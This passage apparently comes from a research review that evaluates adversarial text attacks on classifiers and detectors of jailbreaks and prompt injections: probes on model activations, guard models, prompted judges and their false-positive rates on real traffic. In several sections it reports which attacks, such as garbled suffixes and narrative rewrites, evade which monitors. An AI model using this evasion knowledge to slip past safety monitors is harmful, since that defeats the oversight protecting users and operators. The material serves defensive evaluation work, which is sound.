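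They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the meaning had survived. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Most of the original attack's success depended on edits that the stricter limits rule out. Some of those edits were probably valid, since a limit strict enough to exclude most bad edits also excludes some good ones.

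### Rewritten hate speech, spam and false claims

An attack that changes whole sentences can lose the original meaning in more ways. *HateBench* (2025) tested five attacks on three hate speech classifiers. Three of its authors read 450 altered texts and checked whether each was still hateful and still aimed at the same group. The table gives results for OpenAI's Moderation classifier. The last column is the product of the other two percentages.

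| Attack | Counted success rate | Still equally hateful | Restated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 72.8% | 87.5% | 64% |
| PWWS (words) | 90.3% | 83.3% | 75% |
| TextFooler (words) | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% |
| Paraphrase (sentences) | 93.9% | 44.4% | 42% |

Fewer than half of the successful paraphrases were valid, although paraphrasing had seemed almost as effective as TextFooler. On the other two classifiers, only 35% and 39% of paraphrases were as hateful as the originals. These percentages are rough because each is based on at most 30 texts. The paraphrases also came from a small model, with 3 billion parameters.

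*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a replication study, suggests that invalid attacks can hide an improvement in a classifier. TextFooler's success rate rose by 1.7 percentage points against a newer version of OpenAI's classifier, but fell by 13 points when TextFooler could not change the words that name the targeted group. Becker and colleagues conclude that the new classifier was "plausibly correct" to pass some of the texts from the unrestricted attack, because those texts no longer clearly attacked a protected group. The classifier was still vulnerable to DeepWordBug's misspellings, which succeeded 71% of the time, and 80% of the successful texts that the researchers reviewed were as hateful as before.

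Sultana and colleagues found similar problems when they inspected their own rewrites of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false claims. The rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive. Spam often lost its links, phone numbers and email addresses, and some false claims gained fictional scenarios. They do not say how many texts were affected.

Some of the loss of meaning follows from the method. In the published examples of hateful and toxic text, one model prompted another to keep the meaning but remove the offensive language, which is often what made the text hateful or toxic. In another example, a false claim that a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee became a claim that he had supported it, which could be true. The losses in spam are less serious because a spammer could put the link back, though the link might also be what identifies the message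 as spam.

Rewriting a text does not always change its correct label. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrite invented personal stories so that a lie detection classifier would classify them as truthful. Llama succeeded with 90.6% of the stories. A separate group of 349 people rated whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but the researchers discarded 70 of 293 human rewrites because of low ratings.

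Checking a rewrite against a three-sentence summary is a loose test of meaning, because the rewrite can fit the summary and still lose many details. But the label here depends on whether the events happened, and politer or smoother wording cannot make an invented story true. Hatefulness depends much more on wording, so results on lies are weak evidence of how often rewritten hate speech stays hateful.

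A valid rewrite can also differ detectably from the original. Simple classifiers trained on 30 text features, such as sentence count and reading difficulty, distinguished originals from rewrites with about 80% accuracy. People wrote some of the rewrites and Llama wrote others, and the test did not show whether the classifiers could tell an attack from a harmless paraphrase.

### Why similarity scores do not settle the matter

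Sultana and colleagues had a language model rate how similar each rewrite was to the original, from 1 to 10, and required at least 6 or 7 depending on the model. Older measures can miss a reversal in meaning. BERTScore, which compares the words' numerical representations, gave 0.96 out of 1 to a pair of sentences in which one called a project a complete success and the other called it a complete failure. GPT-4o rated the same pair 1 out of 10.

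A language model can recognise an obvious reversal of meaning and still miss a change that affects the label, because similarity covers the whole message while the label may depend on one aspect of it. "Your edits are hurting this website" has much the same content as a version full of insults, but only the insulting version is toxic. With GPT-4o, rewritten hateful tweets had the highest average similarity of the four reported datasets (8.6), even though hateful texts were among those that tended to lose their aggression. Llama-3-70B also gave high scores to short fragments that had lost most of the original message.

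The search makes errors in the similarity check more common among the final texts, because it stops and counts a success when a version fools the victim model and wrongly passes the check. In the main experiments, the same model was attacker, victim and judge, so it may wrongly pass the same texts that fool it as the victim.

Asking a model for the label directly would be more relevant, but it would not replace human readers. Becker and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels on 86% to 88% of texts. On the original HateBench data, it labeled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. A judge with that bias would count some invalid attacks as valid. Moreover, nobody had selected the HateBench texts to fool a model.

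### Restating success and miss rates

Suppose an attacker tries to alter 100 texts that the victim classifies correctly, and the victim mislabels 60 of the altered texts. Human readers then find that the changes altered the correct label of 18 of those 60 texts (30%). Only 42 successes are valid, so the success rate falls from 60% to 42%. The lower rate may understate the threat, because the attacker might have found valid versions of some of those 18 texts if it had kept searching.

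The correct miss rate depends on how many of the 18 invalid texts the detector had flagged.

| | As first counted | All 18 invalid texts missed | 12 invalid texts flagged, 6 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 60 | 42 | 42 |
| Missed by the detector | 48 | 30 | 42 |
| Miss rate | 80% | 71% | 100% |
| Undetected success rate | 48% | 30% | 42% |

The 30% figure is enough to correct the success rate, but correcting the miss rate and the undetected success rate requires human labels for missed and flagged texts separately. Estimating the 30% also requires human labels, but only for a random sample of the successes.

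According to the labels in the ADDMU study, BAE's attacks on short film review sentences reversed the meaning of 59.7% of missed texts and 13.6% of detected ones. At those rates, a detector that seemed to miss half of the attacks would miss only 32% of the valid ones, meaning those that didn't reverse the meaning. Invalid examples may therefore explain much of why older attacks on short texts seem hard to detect.

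### How much of the invisibility is real

Invalid examples have less effect on a miss rate that is already close to 100%. If m is the measured miss rate and v the share of successes that are invalid, then

miss rate on valid attacks ≥ (m − v) / (1 − v), provided that m is at least v

In the tests on chat models, the prompted detector missed at least 92% of successful rewrites. Even if 60% of those rewrites were invalid, roughly the share in HateBench's paraphrases, and the detector missed all of the invalid ones, it would still have missed at least 80% of the valid attacks. It could have caught half of the valid attacks only if at least 84% of the rewrites were invalid.

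The number of successful attacks is much less certain. For toxic comments rewritten to fool Llama-3-70B, the undetected success rate was about 86%. If only 35% to 44% of those rewrites were still toxic, the rate would drop to between 30% and 38%. The real figure could fall outside that range because a different model wrote the rewrites. People would have to read the comments to determine it.

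## How detectors fare on unfamiliar attacks and real user traffic

Researchers usually tune and test a detector on the same collections of attacks and clean text. A company running a chat service can't do this, because it faces new kinds of attack and its users write differently from the people who compile research datasets. Several 2026 studies measure how much worse detection becomes under these conditions. They mostly cover jailbreaks, prompt injections and openly harmful requests, and most test detectors that read the chat model's internal state.

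### Reading a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) took h from the last token of the user's message, by which point the model has processed the whole message. For Llama-3.1-8B, h contains 4,096 numbers.

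A probe might detect intent that the wording hides, because a model has to work out what a request means before answering. A request for malicious code and a short story built around the same request share few words, but the model needs much of the same information to respond to either. Probes also add little computation, since they read activations the model already computes, but like the detectors RDE and GPS, they need access to the model's internals.

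High accuracy does not show that a probe detects intent. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that probes could score above 98% on familiar data by learning trigger words and typical phrasings of instructions, and then fail on other data (cited in David and Fomin, 2026, *Prompted to Discriminate*).

### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin combined 18 datasets into 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. In the usual test, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In a stricter test, Fomin trained the probe on 17 datasets, tested it on the other, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once. The table gives the AUROC.

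| Model | Same datasets in training and test | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance that a random clean prompt scores higher than a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results also varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the injections in one dataset of tool outputs but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in another. On the same tool outputs, the probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none of the injections. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, but 17.4% of ordinary business emails.

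One likely reason for the drop is that probes learn which dataset a text came from. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only benign text, so a probe could label their texts correctly just by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy.

Fomin does not claim that this shortcut caused the gap. In a version of the probe built on more interpretable features, removing the 14 features that depended most clearly on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, which suggests that the same directions also help identify attacks. A held-out dataset may also be difficult because it contains a kind of attack that the others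 lack.

David and Fomin improved detection on held-out datasets somewhat by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, then reading the activations at the end of that instruction. The average AUROC rose by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not depend on telling the model what to look for.

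### Probes compared with guard models

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which read only text, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge, each time setting the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false-positive rate. Fomin always tested the probe on datasets left out of its training. The table gives the detection rates.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails and documents | Password extraction |
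|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Prompted Llama | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At matched false-positive rates, the probe led on injections at 3.0% and 4.4%, but PromptGuard 2 detected almost twice as many at 0.4%. Fomin summarizes these results as a lead for the probe, but the 0.4% comparison is more important because a busy service would probably need a rate closer to that. PromptGuard 2 had a perfect score on password extraction, but all of those prompts begin with the same system message about a secret password, so a classifier could score 100% by flagging that message. The guard models may also have been trained on some of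 these datasets.

The prompted judge detected between 11% and 93% of injections, depending on which of four wordings was used for its instructions. With the wording that reached 93%, it also flagged 18.9% of clean texts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Of two publicly available classifiers built to detect prompt injection, one detected only 8% of the injections, and the other detected nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of clean texts.

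### Thresholds set on curated prompts

A detector's false-positive rate on research data may not hold for real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* with windowed perplexity and four detectors that use a model's internals, on four chat models from 2023 and 2024.

One of the detectors, MTK, compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then computes the average rank of the k nearest benign ones:

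r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σⱼ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that rank ahead of the j-th nearest benign one. If the three nearest benign prompts rank first, second and fourth, r is 2.33. MTK flags a prompt if the pattern of its r values across the layers is unusual for a benign prompt. The other internal detectors are GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts; HiddenDetect, which looks for activations associated with refusal; and a linear probe.

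Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts. They applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat that real users had sent to a chatbot. The table gives the false-positive rates on these ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
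| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could produce a false-positive rate of up to about 9%, but most of these rates are higher. The benign reference data for MTK and the linear probe also included Dolly prompts, which made other Dolly prompts look unusually safe. This cannot fully explain the increase, because the false-positive rate also rose for perplexity, which uses no reference prompts.

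At the Dolly threshold, MTK detected an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 across twelve jailbreak families. When the researchers reset the threshold to flag about 5% of real users' prompts, the average fell to 57.0%. The linear probe's average fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

### How many alarms are real

Even a false-positive rate of 5% produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If a share π of inputs are attacks, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f, then

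precision (the share of alarms that are real) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table shows what would happen with 100,000 inputs if 100 of them were attacks. The fourth row uses the linear probe on Llama-3, which had the highest average detection rate of any internal detector at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector and threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Attacks detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
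|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, as the Dolly test suggests | 96.5% | 5% | 97 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| MTK, same threshold on real prompts | 96.5% | 23.6% | 97 | 23,576 | 0.4% |
| MTK, threshold reset on real prompts | 57.0% | 5% | 57 | 4,995 | 1.1% |
| Linear probe, threshold reset for 1% | 41.6% | 1% | 42 | 999 | 4.0% |

With the original threshold, a reviewer would have to read about 245 flagged prompts to find one attack. If the service blocked flagged prompts automatically, it would reject nearly a quarter of its legitimate requests.

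For half of MTK's alarms to be real at a detection rate of 57%, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06%, or one clean prompt in 1,750. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false positives on 500 prompts, too few to show whether any detector has a rate that low. If attacks were more common, at one input in 20, 57% detection with a 5% false-positive rate would make 37.5% of alarms real.

### High AUROC with little detection

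On Llama-3, MTK had its best average AUROC, 0.962, but detected only 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Across all the internal detectors and chat models, the highest average detection rate at that false-positive rate was 41.6%, from the linear probe.

The largest failures involved SAA, an attack that appends a garbled string to a harmful request. At 1%, the internal detectors caught no SAA prompts in 13 of the 16 detector-model pairs, and at most 9.8% in the others. Windowed perplexity caught all of them on three models and 25.2% on Vicuna.

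On Llama-2, most SAA prompts scored just below MTK's threshold. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for this attack but detected only 11.4% of the prompts at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6%, it detected all of them. Detection probably rose so sharply because the SAA prompts all repeated the same request and so received similar scores.

Fluent rewrites were not always harder for MTK to detect than garbled text. The next table gives detection rates with thresholds set for 5% false positives on real users' prompts. In PAIR, a language model keeps revising a request until the victim answers it. In PAP, a language model rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal.

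| Attack | Kind of text | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Garbled suffix | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| nanoGCG | Garbled suffix | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| PAIR | Fluent rewrite | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| PAP, written by GPT-4 | Fluent rewrite | 68.2% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 47.7% |
| PAP, written by Llama-2 | Fluent rewrite | 24.3% | 40.5% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

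The PAP rows are imprecise because each is based on fewer than 50 prompts, and these rewrites come from older models. To isolate the effect of the garbled suffix, Tehabsim and colleagues attached SAA suffixes to 850 different requests. Without the suffixes, MTK detected 93.5% of the requests on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. With them, it detected 11.2% and 0.7%. On these models, the suffixes made MTK less likely to flag a prompt, even though they make it look more suspicious to a person. Using both kinds of detector would help, but the operator would have to divide the tolerable false alarms between them.

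Adding examples of the missed attack, SAA, to the reference prompts had mixed effects. With 200 SAA-like prompts among the malicious references, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds a newly discovered attack this way would need to retest the detector on all the older attacks.

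### Forty kinds of attack

*MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better detection of unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested 40 attack mechanisms on five open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. The mechanisms fall into eight categories and range from garbled suffixes and persuasive rewrites to poisoned databases and hidden triggers planted during training.

MechAudit reads each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt and compresses them to a common format. A classifier trained on known attacks then scores them, and a second test measures how far they lie from the activations of benign prompts. The detector raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, and each test is allotted half of the permitted false alarms.

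When the researchers left one mechanism out of the training data, MechAudit detected 81.1% of its attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.70%. When they left out a whole category, it still detected 78.1% at 0.66%. Both detection rates are far above the averages Tehabsim and colleagues found at a 1% false-positive rate, probably in part because MechAudit trained on dozens of other attack mechanisms, while their reference data consisted mostly of plain harmful requests. The clean texts included difficult cases such as encoded text and harmless discussions of security, but they were not a sample of real user traffic.

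A simple classifier that looked only at short sequences in the text detected 92.7% of the held-out attacks on average, more than MechAudit did. Many of the attacks evidently share surface patterns, so MechAudit's average is weak evidence that activations reveal hidden intent. MechAudit's advantage was that it detected at least 50.4% of the attacks for every mechanism, whereas the text classifier detected none for its worst one, which an attacker could find and use repeatedly.

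MechAudit also needs a new threshold for each chat model. When Guo and colleagues used a threshold from one model on another and also left out the attack's category, detection fell to 5.0%, although the AUROC was still 0.915.

An alarm is weak evidence of whether the attack worked. Guo and colleagues tried to predict from the activations which attacks had succeeded, and their AUROC was 0.512, about the same as guessing. MechAudit's overall miss rate may therefore differ from its miss rate on successful attacks.

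### Modelling only ordinary inputs

A detector that learns only what safe prompts look like needs no examples of attacks. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built such a detector, T3, from about 40,000 curated prompts. T3 uses three separate models, rather than the chat model's activations, to convert each prompt into numerical representations of its meaning. It flags a prompt that lies unusually far from its nearest safe neighbours.

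T3 did very well on hateful and offensive text. With its threshold set to detect 95% of the offensive texts in OffensEval, a dataset of tweets, it flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts. But the safe prompts were mostly instructions and questions, so a detector could separate the two just by recognising tweets, much as Fomin's probes could exploit differences between datasets.

T3 did much worse on requests for harmful help, which look more like ordinary prompts. At the same 95% detection rate, the better of its two versions flagged 15.8% of safe prompts on the AdvBench benchmark and more than 45% on each of the five others. Those safe prompts came from the same curated collections T3 learned from, including Dolly, so its false-positive rate on real users' prompts could well be higher.

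Ganguly and colleagues assume that an attack must depart from typical language. They did not test injections written to match the document they appear in, which are meant to avoid such departures.

### Classifiers for deployed systems

Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments behind these probes, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The table compares their selected probe with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge the text.

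| Input | Selected probe | Linear probe | Prompted Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreak methods | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| *Clean inputs flagged* | | | |
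| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole input, so a short harmful request buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the score. The selected probe largely solves this problem by scoring short windows of ten tokens and using the highest score.

The narrative rewrites are the most relevant test of fluent camouflage. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story or scenario, and another model checked that the victim model's answer was still harmful. The rewrites raised the selected probe's miss rate from 8.6% to 42.5%, whereas known jailbreak methods, such as adding a suffix, lowered it to 2.4%. The linear probe did worse on the known methods than on the rewrites, so which type of attack was harder to detect again depended on the detector.

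Prompted Gemini missed half as many of the narrative rewrites as the selected probe. If activations reliably revealed the intent behind a story, the probe should have had the advantage. The comparison is not quite equal, because prompted Gemini also flagged twice as many harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues recommend combining the two, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing about 8% of inputs to the language model. This combination had a lower overall error than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty.

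In November 2026, the company Reflection AI reported better results with a probe that keeps a running summary of the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained the probe on more than a million labelled segments of conversations with AI agents. When its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful segments, while a language model reading the same text detected 72.7%.

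The threshold also worked better on new traffic than those of Tehabsim and colleagues, likely in part because more than half of the training conversations came from real deployments. It flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations in the main test set and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. It flagged 5.7% of harmless security requests, about ten times the rate for ordinary coding. On standalone security requests, the language models that read text did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

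Alfano and colleagues also measured the undetected success rate, the share of all attack attempts that succeed without being detected. An automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Reflection's model. When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, the probe missed about 7% of them, for an undetected success rate of 0.56%. However, the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

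The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so it could not learn how to avoid detection. Fomin reports that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including twelve that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in 2025. An attacker who could test prompts against Reflection's model and probe together would probably succeed undetected more than 0.56% of the time.
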